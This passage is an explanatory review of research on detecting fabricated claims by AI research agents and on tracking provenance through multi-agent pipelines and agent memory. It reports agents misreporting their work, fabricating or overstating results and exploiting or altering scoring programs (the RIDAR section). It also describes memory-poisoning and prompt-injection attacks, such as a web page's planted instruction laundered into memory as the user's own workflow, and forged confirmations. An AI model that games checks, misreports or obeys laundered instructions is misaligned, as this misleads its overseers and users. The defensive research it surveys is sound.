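Labels and graphs can trace the invented 25 buses through the pipeline, and a rollback can undo their effects, but only after someone has learned that the figure is invented. The runtime may record accurately that the extractor wrote the table, the analyst read it and the writer repeated the total, without revealing that the figure is false. Some researchers therefore start with detection, comparing what agents assert with the evidence, and use lineage for the cleanup.

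Wording alone rarely shows that a statement is false. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 plainly worded falsehoods in an agent's memory, and a text filter that caught most hidden instructions rejected none of them.

### How RIDAR searches a run

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, present a detector for AI agents that do research. It looks for 14 types of integrity violation.

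| Stage of research | Types of violation |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Presenting known ideas as new; claiming novelty without a proper search |
| Literature | Giving false bibliographic details; citing a real source for something it doesn't support |
| Experiments | Breaking the task's rules; fabricating results; leaving out unfavorable results; designing a test to favor the method; changing the design to suit the results; letting test data shape the method; exploiting the scoring program; altering the scoring program |
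| Writing | Misdescribing work that really took place; overstating a result |

Two agents, based on models from different developers, examine the log of a finished run. The first reads it segment by segment, answers 22 questions about each segment and proposes violations. The second checks each proposal against the log and looks for anything the first missed. Ordinary code makes sure the first agent covers every segment and that the numbers it quotes appear in the log.

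In one run, an agent combined several image classifiers and tested its selection by repeating it on 40 random resamples of the data. Three of the models were selected in 38, 25 and 22 of the resamples. The agent then added another model without repeating the test, and reported that the core models had been selected in more than 90 percent of resamples. This was true of only one model. The log contained the real counts, but someone had to compare them with the agent's claim to find the error.

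To measure RIDAR's accuracy, 17 AI researchers marked the violations in 60 runs, and a language model matched RIDAR's findings to theirs. Of RIDAR's findings, 87.1 percent matched a marked violation (precision), and RIDAR found 83.3 percent of the marked violations (recall). F1, which combines the two, was 85.2 percent. Using a weaker model for the second agent lowered recall by 28.9 percentage points.

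### What the 99.7 percent figure counts

Siow and colleagues then applied RIDAR to 300 other runs, in which six combinations of model and agent software each attempted 50 tasks in machine learning and mathematics. RIDAR reported 3,964 violations, an average of 13.2 per run, and flagged 299 of the 300 runs.

If RIDAR was as precise here as on the 60 marked runs, about 510 of these findings are false alarms. That doesn't show how many runs it flagged wrongly, but another of the published results allows a rough estimate. For each marked run, Siow and colleagues also checked whether RIDAR correctly judged which of the 14 types occurred at all, which makes 60 × 14 = 840 judgments. The precision, recall and accuracy they give for these judgments imply that a type was absent in 521 cases and that RIDAR wrongly reported it in 35 of them, or 6.7 percent. If false alarms for different types are independent,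 the probability that a run with no violations escapes all 14 is

(1 − 0.067)¹⁴ ≈ 0.38.

RIDAR would therefore flag about 62 percent of clean runs, so a flag alone is weak evidence against any one run. But if 38 percent of clean runs go unflagged and only one of the 300 runs did, probably only about three were clean. Correcting for false alarms would lower the figure from 99.7 percent to roughly 99 percent, provided that RIDAR doesn't produce them more often with other agents and tasks.

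The definition of a violation matters more. RIDAR counts minor faults, and it counts a false statement in a report even if the agent admitted the fault during the run. Misdescribed work and overstated results make up 57.6 percent of the findings. Agents also had unusual opportunities to break rules, because some tasks left the test answers within reach and the environment deliberately didn't enforce the stated time limits. The 99.7 percent is therefore the share of runs with at least one reported fault of any size, and the share with fabricated data could be much lower.

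A second version of RIDAR monitors an agent while it works and prompts it to correct violations before it finishes. Siow and colleagues compared 60 pairs of monitored and unmonitored runs across 20 tasks and three combinations of model and agent software. Runs ended with an average of 14.9 violations without monitoring and 9.4 with it. RIDAR counted the violations, so both averages omit faults it can't recognize. In eight pairs, the monitored run ended with more violations than the unmonitored one. The live monitor had missed 85 percent of the violations left in those eight monitored runs, while agents that received feedback usually acted on it.

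### What EviBound's gates check

Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, proposes a stricter rule: a system should not accept an agent's claim of success unless stored records back it up. The records are in MLflow, a program that gives each experiment an ID and stores its files and measurements. EviBound adds two gates:

1. **Approval.** Before the work starts, this gate checks that the plan specifies the ID, files and measurements that will count as evidence.
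2. **Verification.** After the work ends, this gate asks MLflow whether the experiment exists, has finished and has produced the required files. If the plan sets a range for a measurement, the gate checks that too.

Chen tried three setups on eight small tasks, once each, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

| Setup | Tasks verified | Hallucination rate given by Chen |
|---|---|---|
| No gates | 0 of 8 | 100% |
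| Verification only | 5 or 6 of 8 | 25% |
| Both gates | 7 of 8 | 0% |

Without gates, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks but had no verifiable evidence for any of them. However, this setup didn't require it to store anything in MLflow, so the agent may have completed some tasks without leaving the records that the test checked for.

The 25 percent is doubtful too. It represents two tasks, but according to Chen's case studies, the verification gate rejected both. Chen defines a hallucination as a task that the system marks as verified despite missing evidence, so neither task should count. In these two cases, the approval gate only kept the agent from doing work that verification would have rejected. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether verification alone passed five tasks or six.

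With both gates, seven tasks passed and the approval gate stopped the eighth because its plan contained placeholders instead of real values. The gates can confirm that evidence exists, but not that it is true. One task passes if a folder called "synthetic_fallback_data" contains the expected files. An extractor that saved an invented table under the right file name would also pass, and a range check would probably not reject a figure as plausible as 25 buses.

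### Checks before a claim enters shared memory

When agents share a memory, a false entry can mislead every agent that later reads it. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* therefore recommends checking each output before an agent saves it. An automatic filter scores the output against a reference text and rejects or flags it if the score is too low. For important outputs, a second model checks whether the original context supports the output. The system stores the check results with the memory entry. If it detects a fabrication, it flags everything the agent saved in the same session and notifies the other agents to discard those entries.

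Such a check is only as reliable as its reference text. If the southern inventory never loaded, nothing in the context supports the extractor's figure of 25, and the check should reject it. But if the extractor copied 250 from the poisoned wiki page, and the check uses that page as its reference text, the false figure will pass.

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of deciding what to admit to shared memory. In each simulation, six agents shared a memory for six rounds, then a separate model answered a question from that memory alone. The researchers ran 100 simulations for each of four models, including Claude Opus 5.

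| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims kept out | True claims kept out |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges the claim and its evidence | 0–68% | 0–68% |
| An authoritative source must support it, with no contradiction | 84–88% | 52–87% |

The ranges cover the four models. The judges that rejected more than half of the false claims also rejected more than half of the true ones. Li and colleagues also tested a published consistency check, which compares a claim with its cited sources and with related memories. It rejected at most 1 percent of the false claims with three of the models and 18 percent with the fourth. These rates were low because the sources supported the false claims.

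The rule that kept out the most false claims relied on the type of source, so it was a check of origin. It failed in a test where a false claim arrived in a document labeled as an official register, and the answering model repeated the claim in 70 percent of cases.

When a single false claim entered the memory and no true claim contradicted it, the answering model repeated it 97 to 99 percent of the time. The model had no other source to consult, so these rates may not apply to agents that can look things up.

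### Checking claims with the records at hand

Supporters of provenance can reply that good content checks depend on it. Wang and colleagues note that if an agent saves a memory without recording its source, a later check can examine only the entry's content. RIDAR needs the log of the whole run, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues needed the agents' files to distinguish misplaced numbers from missing ones. Lineage can also show that five summaries of one press release are a single source. Li and colleagues tested a rule that was given perfect information about which sources were copies. It rejected every claim whose only second source was a copy, but it still admitted 95 percent of the false claims that had a separately written second source.

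Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, measured how much an auditor gains from a research agent's records. They compared their own system, DiscoveryAgent, with Kosmos and a general coding agent, all of which had worked on classifying stars whose brightness varies. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and had Claude models corrupt 25 of them, for example by changing a number, exaggerating an effect or removing a caveat. They repeated this with five different selections of claims per system.

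The auditor was a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same tools and instructions each time. It labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as detecting a corruption. In a control test, it received the report without the records.

| System | Records available to the auditor | F1 without the records |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | Saved states for each round and query, with every version of the code | 0.268 |
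| Kosmos | 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files | 0.135 |
| Coding agent | One working folder of logs, code, data and figures | 0.315 |

With the records, F1 rose to 0.965 for DiscoveryAgent. It was lower for the other two systems, and the gap widened when Queen and colleagues used weaker models as auditors. Some of the errors the auditor missed were hard to find in the files. One corrupted Kosmos claim gave the share of stars with data in one color band as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3 percent. Only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary didn't include the true value and only referred to the file that did. For the coding agent, all three audits of one claim missed that a warning had been removed. The warning was that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it, and the evidence for this was scattered across separate experiments.

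The control test isolates the value of records, since the report, the corruptions and the auditor stay the same. But the scores without records are lower than guessing would produce. Half the claims were corrupt, so an auditor that called all 50 claims misrepresented would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The auditor probably answered "uncertain" often, which is sensible without evidence but earns no credit.

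The comparison between systems does not isolate the effect of how DiscoveryAgent organizes its records. Each system did its own research, so the claims, the amount of evidence and the layout of the files all differed. A cleaner test would give the auditor the same run's records in two layouts. Queen and colleagues checked whether the corruptions in DiscoveryAgent's records were easier to spot. They had language models rate the difficulty of each corruption without telling them which system it came from, and DiscoveryAgent kept its advantage among corruptions of similar difficulty. Still, the experiment covers only one task and one run per system.

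In a smaller study, eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to find errors in a paper with 36 planted ones. The four who had an audit agent and the full records found 3.5 of them on average, while the four who had only the paper and the code found 0.25. The second group could not use AI tools, so the difference could come from the AI help, the records or both.

Outside auditors often have no such records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that code had been released for 83 percent of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38 percent.

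In both of DiscoveryAgent's tests, the errors entered the text after the research, so the records still contained the correct version. An agent's own invention is harder to catch this way. The final report's figure of 25 buses matches the extractor's table, so an auditor who stopped there would mark it as supported. The auditor would have to go back one more step, to the runtime's record that the inventory never opened, to discover that the figure was invented.

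## Does provenance survive summarization by a model?

The analyst and the writer have both reworded the figure of 25 buses by the time an auditor starts to trace it. Almost every handoff in such a pipeline is a summary, and a summary can keep a number but drop its source or the warning that nobody has checked the number.

### One claim through five agents

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed individual claims through a chain of five agents. The claims came from FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims for fact-checking against Wikipedia. They used only claims labeled "not enough info", which the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary for the next agent", but received no new evidence to check the claim against.

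The agents ran on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Granite 3.3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3. In one type of chain, the same model filled all five positions, and Cao and Dou pooled the results across the five models. The other type used all five models in the fixed order Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Each claim went through every chain three times with different random seeds.

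At first the agents exchanged plain text. Cao and Dou then repeated the runs with structured records that had separate fields for the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of handoffs. Each agent received a record and had to return one.

A small model trained to detect entailment compared each output with the original claim. If each entailed the other, the output counted as equivalent. If only the output entailed the claim, it counted as an expansion. For example, "The city has 65 electric buses, all delivered since 2024" would be an expansion of the claim about 65 buses. The table gives the results after the fifth agent.

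| Final output | Text only, one model | Text only, mixed | Records, one model | Records, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 31.33% | 96.95% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 28.93% | 0.49% | 0.67% |
| Contracted | 3.87% | 6.73% | 0.04% | 0.13% |
| Contradicted | 11.37% | 20.67% | 1.57% | 2.07% |
| Drifted or lost | 7.43% | 12.33% | 0.95% | 1.40% |

A claim that lacks evidence can also be false, so some of the contradictions may be corrections from the models' own knowledge, like those Jamshidi and colleagues observed in their chains. The expansions are more worrying in a pipeline. By the end of the mixed text-only chain, 59 percent of the average output had no support in the original claim or any evidence, compared with 2.9 percent with records.

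When every agent used the same model, most of the loss occurred at the first agent, after which only 74.73 percent of outputs were still equivalent. The next four agents together lowered that figure by another 12 points. In the mixed chain, the largest drop occurred at Mistral, from 79.27 to 41.60 percent. Because the order of the models never changed, Cao and Dou can't say how much of this drop was due to Mistral and how much to its position in the chain.

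The records told the agents where a claim came from and also gave the claim its own field to copy. Cao and Dou leave separating these two effects to future work, so the gain may come more from the field than from the provenance. A third set of runs, with the same fields but no provenance, would separate them.

### How often the record stayed intact

Cao and Dou also checked whether the agents preserved the provenance fields. An output passed only if it met five conditions:

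- It was valid JSON, a standard format for labeled fields, and included the text of a claim.
- It gave the support status that the agent had received.
- It named the same source.
- It kept the evidence.
- Its list of earlier steps and its count of handoffs matched the current stage.

| Stage | One model throughout | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.51% | 100% (Qwen) |
| 2 | 84.32% | 100% (Gemma) |
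| 3 | 91.92% | 99.67% (Llama) |
| 4 | 93.57% | 64.60% (Mistral) |
| 5 | 91.45% | 99.93% (Granite) |

These rates measure how well each agent's output matches its input, not the original record. Granite's 99.93 percent therefore doesn't mean that the mixed chain delivered almost every record intact. If an earlier agent had changed a claim's status from "unsupported" to "supported" and the change had reached the next agent, that agent would be scored as correct for copying the error.

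For a single-model chain, the share of records that passed at all five stages is unknown. As an illustration, if the stages were independent, it would be

0.9051 × 0.8432 × 0.9192 × 0.9357 × 0.9145 ≈ 0.60.

Failures probably aren't independent, because some claims and some models are likely to cause failures repeatedly. The share of records that passed every stage could range from 52 percent, if no record failed twice, to 84 percent, the pass rate at the worst stage, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. For the mixed chain, the share must lie between 64.2 and 64.6 percent, whether or not the stages are independent, because nearly all the failures occurred at one stage.

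A failure can also be minor. A wrong count of handoffs has the same effect on the rate as a missing source, although only the missing source would stop an auditor.

### Copying a claim and condensing documents

A short message can pass through several agents without losing anything. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent briefs of twelve invented facts through six agents and told each agent to reissue the complete brief. When every agent ran DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3 percent of the facts survived in each of five formats. All of them survived in ordinary prose when the prompt told the agents to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61 and 82 percent survived, depending on the format.

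The result supports the suspicion that form explains part of the gain in Cao and Dou's experiment, since Zeng's agents received no provenance. In the chains with the small model, Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third agent. The wrong name remained after the sixth agent in 83 to 100 percent of chains, about as often as the right name survived in unaltered chains, so the format protects invented statements as well as true ones.

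Real handoffs usually involve more than copying. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on repeated document edits. In the longest test, even the strongest model, GPT 5.4, had fallen below 60 percent after 50 round trips, and new errors kept appearing even though the edits repeated.

Condensing several documents adds a difficulty that copying or editing a single text doesn't have. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, gives three causes: sources repeat one another, they disagree, and a single sentence may need support from several of them. Suppose the analyst condenses the two depot inventories and the press release into "The city has 65 electric buses." In Green and colleagues' notation, that sentence's provenance is A·B + C. None of the three documents contains this expression, so the analyst can't copy it. In Cao and Dou's experiment, by contrast,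 the correct source was already in a field of the input.

Guan's system, CAMS, builds the missing links before it writes the summary:

1. **Extract.** A model splits each document into single claims and copies out a verbatim quotation for each. Ordinary code then finds the quotation in the document and stores its position. If it can't find the quotation, it discards the claim.
2. **Merge.** The system groups claims that mean the same thing, and the group keeps the positions of all its members. Claims with similar wording can disagree, as "30 killed" and "47 killed" do, so a second model checks that each claim entails the other. Without this check, the precision of the merging fell from 90 to 71 percent.
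3. **Select and write.** The system picks the most important groups, and a model turns them into prose with a group number at the end of every sentence.
4. **Verify.** Another model checks each sentence against the passages it cites. The system tries to repair sentences that fail, and drops them if it can't.

A stored table connects the group numbers to the passages. The writing model can reword a claim completely without changing this table, so a reader can trace every sentence in the summary to an exact place in a document. Guan calls this an invariant because it holds however badly the models perform.

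The invariant guarantees that a sentence has a source location, but not that the passage there supports it. The extracting model can misread its quotation or fill in the wrong name for a pronoun. The code can match the quotation to the same words elsewhere in the document, the merging step can join claims that differ slightly, and the final check can be wrong. On 450 statements that needed at least two documents, CAMS found 64 percent of the supporting sources, up from 38 percent, but still missed more than a third. If the press release turned out to be wrong, a search for everything that relied on it could therefore miss a sentence for which CAMS had recorded only the inventories.

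### Memory that sounds more certain than its source

An agent's long-term memory is also a series of summaries. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, which use a model to rewrite conversations as short facts. In one case, the remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion became the statement that Alice's clearance was "admin". Both products turned hedged remarks into firm statements every time, while a plain store that kept the original wording never did.

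The loss of a hedge changed what agents did next. Kwon put a false statement about Alice's clearance in the memory of five models and asked them to decide on access requests. They granted the same requests whether the statement stood alone or was attributed to a "system of record". With Alice listed as "probably" an admin, two of the models granted nothing and the other three granted far less. Memory can also mislead agents without an attacker. When a remark had once been true and the store never received the correction, both products kept it as a current fact, so a stale record looked the same as a fresh one.

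In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how attackers can exploit the same process. MemLineage is designed to prevent this kind of provenance laundering. In one example, a web page contains the instruction "resume workflow PM-A011 for future monitor setup". The agent then saves this in memory as the user's own workflow. When the user later asks for help with a monitor, the instruction appears to come from the user.

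Xu and colleagues had six open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, write memories for 96 malicious cases adapted from AgentDojo. They counted a memory as laundered if it presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. The laundering rate ranged from 95.8 to 100 percent across the models, but the memories led to the attacker's action in only 5 to 49 percent of cases. A test that counted only successful attacks would have missed most of the laundered entries, which stay in memory and can affect a later task.

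These rates come from small models given a prompt that asked for helpful memories and didn't mention sources. A larger model or a more careful prompt might do better.

### Filters that arrive after the summary

Xu and colleagues compared several places to put a defense. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on three sets of memories. The starting rate in the AgentDojo column is low because its memories seldom triggered the action.

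| Defense | Synthetic cases, Qwen2.5-3B | Synthetic cases, Llama 3 8B | AgentDojo cases, Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Filter for signs of an outside origin | 86.7% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Filter for risky content | 26.7% | 30.0% | 3.1% |
| Origin written into the memory text | 96.7% | 100% | 21.9% |
| PPMF | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filter for signs of an outside origin had no effect because the summaries no longer contained any. The content filter, which looked for things like web addresses and payment terms, stopped many attacks but also blocked half the legitimate actions in the synthetic cases. Asking a model to infer the origin from the wording didn't help. In a separate test, a strict version blocked every legitimate action, and a lenient one let 98.4 percent of attacks through.

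In the fourth row, the memory writer was prompted to include readable notes on where information came from, so provenance could survive in the text. Attacks still succeeded at least as often as before. The agent was not required to act on the notes, and the rest of the memory still contained instructions for it to follow.

### No more authority than the least trusted source

PPMF, short for Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, is the system that Xu and colleagues propose. The runtime records the source of each observation when it arrives and stores that label beside the memory text. The label has one of six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. For any claim *q* in a memory, PPMF applies the rule

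authority(*q*) ≤ min { authority(*s*) : *s* is a source that supports *q* }.

A claim gets no more authority than its least trusted source, however the model words it. Its authority can rise only if the runtime records a separate event, such as the user's confirmation of that action and target. A phrase like "the user has confirmed this" in the memory does not raise it.

Before each tool call, PPMF compares the authority of the memories that led to the call with the call's risk. External content is enough for reading or searching. Opening a saved workflow requires user history, and sending an email, making a purchase or changing a password requires the user's confirmation. The agent can therefore keep using what it learned from a web page, but can't make a payment on that basis alone.

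The minimum works like the join rule in information-flow control, but PPMF applies it to individual claims. If one memory entry combines an address from the southern depot's inventory with the figure of 250 buses from the public wiki page, the simple join rule would mark the whole entry as untrusted. PPMF can keep the inventory's higher level for the address and give the figure of 250 the wiki page's level.

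PPMF must know which source supports which claim. It follows explicit memory identifiers where they exist. Otherwise, it matches details of the tool call, such as accounts, files or web addresses, with those stored alongside the memories. If the match is unclear, it applies the lowest level among the candidates. This method works better for actions with a definite target than for prose, because a number in a report, such as 25 or 250 buses, is not an account or an address, and many memories may mention it.

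No unauthorized high-risk action got past PPMF in the main tests, including 629 malicious cases derived from recorded AgentDojo runs. The result depends on intact metadata from the runtime. An item with the label "external" can never reach the level of a user's confirmation, so once the labels are right, the zero follows almost directly from the rule. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when they are wrong:

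| Change to the metadata | Successful attacks | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 20% of source labels missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risk labels lowered to "read" | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing labels reduce the amount of useful work the system completes but don't make it less safe, because PPMF treats an unlabeled item as unknown. Forged labels let attacks through at roughly the rate at which labels are forged.

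One comparison in the study makes PPMF look better than it should. In the AgentDojo cases with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 1 of the 24 legitimate actions succeeded without any defense, while all 24 succeeded with PPMF. A gate that only blocks actions can't raise this number, so the difference must come from PPMF's memory entries or from the way the test counted success. Xu and colleagues tested only single agents, and they list the transfer of authority between agents among the cases they did not fully cover. In a multi-agent pipeline, the extractor's label would have to reach the analyst along with the table.

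### Poison that a trusted tool passes on

An intact label can still give the wrong origin. Singh (2026) examined this in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* using Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact instead of a single value. Nous updates the probabilities with every new report, according to the report's reliability.

In Singh's first version, a model estimated reliability from the wording. A false claim in the style of "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified" received 0.96 on average, and hedged phrasing received 0.25. An attacker who controls the text therefore controls the score. Singh's remedy is to set

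reliability = min(trust in the channel, confidence of the wording),

so that confident wording can't raise a report above the level of the channel it came through.

This resists repetition when the source is rated unreliable. Suppose the two candidate values in memory are 25 and 250 buses, and a report of 250 arrives with reliability *r*. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 250 against 25 by *r*/(1 − *r*). For a web page with *r* = 0.2, the factor is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so each repetition makes 250 less likely. At *r* = 0.5, a report changes nothing. If the same claim arrives through a tool with *r* = 0.9, the factor is 9, and a few repetitions are enough to replace the correct value, 25, with 250.

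In Singh's simulations, the memory began with four trusted reports of the true value, and an attacker added up to 50 false ones through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. No attack succeeded in 400 trials for each number of false reports. When a trusted tool passed on the same false content and the memory gave that content the tool's trust level, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. It fell back to 0 when the content kept the low trust level of its original source.

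The protection also works against true reports. With only two candidates, a reliability below 0.5 makes any report count as evidence against its own claim. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average. A corrected inventory that reached the agents through a public web page would be treated the same way.

Singh ran all of this in a synthetic setting and assigned the correct level of trust to every channel. Singh did not build the tracking that would carry an origin through a real tool, but calls it a hard requirement of the defense. MemLineage's derivation graph could provide this tracking, although the distrust it carries forward can fade over several rewritings if the weights of the links decay.

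### Provenance in the text and provenance outside it

A summary can preserve provenance if it records it in a fixed form, such as a label. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models sets of five web pages that repeated one claim about a fictional subject and all depended on a single weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, GPT-4o judged the origin correctly in 97 of 100 cases. But when the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a label reduced that number to 3.

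The 97 correct judgments show that GPT-4o understood the sources, so the failure occurred in the handoff. In a further test, Jiao and colleagues took four OpenAI models that had often accepted weak claims and gave them a correct verdict on each claim, either in a labeled field or in a standard sentence. The models then presented none of the 400 weak claims as established and accepted all 384 well-supported ones.

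The form of the provenance mattered as much as its presence. GPT-4o mini, the model that most often accepted weak claims, presented the claim as established in 22 of 30 cases when given the full graph of citations. It never did so when given the verdict. Newer models read the evidence better, and GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models accepted at most 5 percent of the weak claims in the main test. When Jiao and colleagues removed clues from the wording so that only the citation links differed, GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus were the only models that clearly distinguished one shared source from two independent ones.

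Labels inside the text also work only if the model reading them acts on them. Kwon added the tag "unverified" to the false memories from mem0, and the five models still granted between 28 and 52 percent of requests. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Kwon also tested three models with a reliable, independent staff directory to consult, and they decided every case correctly.

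A record of origin kept outside the text doesn't depend on what a model repeats. The runtime gives an item an identifier, stores the item's origin under it, and attaches the identifier to whatever the model produces from the item. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proves that this independence holds in a formal model of agent memory. A paraphrase changes only the content and the links that the author of the text can edit, and the check on authority uses neither. Labels that software derives from the wording can be lost when the wording changes. In an example from *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), a note about a bug in "Project Titan" becomes a note about a "flagship project" and finally "Improved login security". Software that searches for the project's name would lose the confidentiality label at the first rewriting.

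Many of the fields that agents damaged in Cao and Dou's experiment could have stayed outside the text in this way. The software around the agents already had the correct source, status and handoff count, since it used them to score the outputs. It could have attached them to each new version of the claim without asking a model to copy them.

Existing memory products differ in whether they record where a fact came from. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which compares its own design with others, mem0 loses the source when it updates a fact, Mastra keeps no sources after condensing its log, and Hindsight keeps a link from each fact to its source.

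Keeping the original material also makes it possible to repair a poor summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) replaced agents' experience in simulated worlds with their own short notes, and all six models lost information at the handoff. Notes written by agents that could read the full record recovered most of what was lost.

As with any other model call, an outside record of a summary shows which files the model was given, but not which file each claim came from. If the analyst condenses twelve files into a page of notes, the runtime can record all twelve as sources for the page but can't identify which one contained the figure of 25 buses.

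## How finely must dependence be recorded?

If one of those twelve files turns out to be wrong, the runtime's record makes the whole page of notes suspect, including the claims that came from the other eleven. A finer record could rule out those claims as suspects, provided it links each one to the right file. If the record omits real dependencies, bad figures stay in use, and if it includes too many, someone has to check or redo sound work.

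The unit of the record largely determines which mistake is more likely. Suppose the searcher collected the poisoned wiki page, which lists 250 buses at the southern depot, and the error reached the final report.

| Unit | What becomes suspect along with the wiki page |
|---|---|
| Run | Everything the four agents produced |
| Message | Every message from an agent that had the page, or anything derived from it, in its context |
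| Document | Every file that drew on the page, in full |
| Claim | The 250 buses, the total and the average, but not the number of routes |
| Token | The individual words and digits that came from the page |

Many systems record dependence in coarse units. *Flowsh* (2026), a program through which agents run commands, keeps one label for each file and one for each command. If the extractor adds a single line from the wiki page to its table, the entire table becomes untrusted, and so does the output of any command that later reads it.

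*Agent-Sentry* (2026) keeps separate links for each argument of a tool call, such as the recipient and the text of an email. A policy can then accept text from a web page while requiring that the recipient's address come from the user. If the system can't identify an argument's source, it treats the source as hostile.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests dividing text for labelling at boundaries that already exist, such as those between messages, between user text and tool output, or between the websites that text came from. It points out that the boundaries between tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, don't show which stretches of text should share a label.

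### Label creep in simulated teams of agents

Developers who keep a coarse unit can still try to limit over-tainting, also called label creep, by arranging the agents differently. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, November 2026) simulated how much this helps. The simulation used no language model. Each task was a set of tool calls, some of which needed the output of others, and certain calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label. An agent that received labeled material kept the label permanently and passed it on with its context. These labels marked confidential data, but distrust labels spread by the same join rule.

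Gregory and colleagues varied five things:

- **Connections.** The agents formed a mesh (everyone linked to everyone), a ring, a star, a hierarchy or one of five random networks.
- **Number of agents.** Teams had 5 to 20 agents with tools.
- **Size of the task.** Tasks had 4 to 20 tool calls.
- **Number of labeled calls.** Between 4 and 20 calls in a 20-call task introduced the label.
- **Placement of labeled calls.** The simulation either scattered them at random or concentrated them in particular agents.

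They measured utility loss as the share of affected calls:

loss = (calls that introduce the label or run under it) / (all calls)

They also calculated the excess loss over an ideal network with only the direct links that the task needs. With 4 labeled calls in a 20-call task and five agents, the excess was about 5 percentage points for the star, 4 for the hierarchy and 3 for the ring, while the mesh had none.

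The star does badly because every message passes through its hub. If the searcher sends the wiki page to the extractor this way, the hub becomes untrusted. When the hub later forwards something harmless to the writer, the writer becomes untrusted too. In a mesh, the searcher sends the page straight to the extractor, so no third agent receives it.

Across the nine fixed networks, utility loss had a rank correlation of −0.96 with density (the share of possible links that exist) and up to 0.87 with the average number of steps between agents. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Both correlations come from only nine small networks, and density and distance are so closely related that the correlations are hardly separate findings.

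Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparse random network can come close to the mesh with far fewer links to monitor. In their example, each link has a 30 percent chance of existing, so the network should need 70 percent fewer links than the mesh. But the five-agent network they generated this way happened to have 7 of the 10 possible links, so its good result is weak evidence about sparse networks.

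Adding agents lowered the loss, since each agent's separate context helps contain the label, but it also adds links to monitor. A mesh of 5 agents has 10 links, and a mesh of 20 has 190. Concentrating the labeled calls in particular agents lowered the loss in every network.

None of these changes removed the loss. Even in the ideal network, the label spreads from a labeled call to every call that needs its output and stays with the agent that made the call. Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss and that developers also need declassification, a controlled way of removing labels.

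The size of the loss is harder to interpret. In a 20-call task with 10 labeled calls, the loss is at least 50 percent by definition. The measure also counts every labeled call, whether or not a real policy would block it. Because each simulated agent had one label for everything it knew, the result doesn't show how much labeling individual messages or claims would reduce the loss.

### Answering again without the untrusted documents

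By default, FIDES applies the join rule to everything in a model's context. Costa and colleagues write that this is "sound but may be overly conservative", and mention a more permissive method that FIDES could adopt. In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024), Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues keep only the labels of inputs that the answer needs, then have the model answer again without the other inputs.

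Suppose the analyst has the two trusted depot inventories and a version of the wiki page that contains no fabricated data but is still untrusted. The analyst answers that the city has 65 electric buses.

1. The model answers from all three documents.
2. The software removes the wiki page and measures how likely the same model finds the original answer now.
3. If the answer is still about as likely, the model answers again from the inventories alone.
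4. The software discards the original answer and passes on the new one, with the label "trusted".

For the second step, let *U*(*C*) be a score for how well the model predicts the original answer from the full context *C*, and *U*(*C*′) the same score for the reduced context *C*′. The software accepts the reduced context if

*U*(*C*) − *U*(*C*′) ≤ λ,

where λ is the largest drop it tolerates. It doesn't have to try every subset of documents. With only two labels, it compares the full context with the trusted documents, and with more labels it tries one reduced context for each label that could improve the result.

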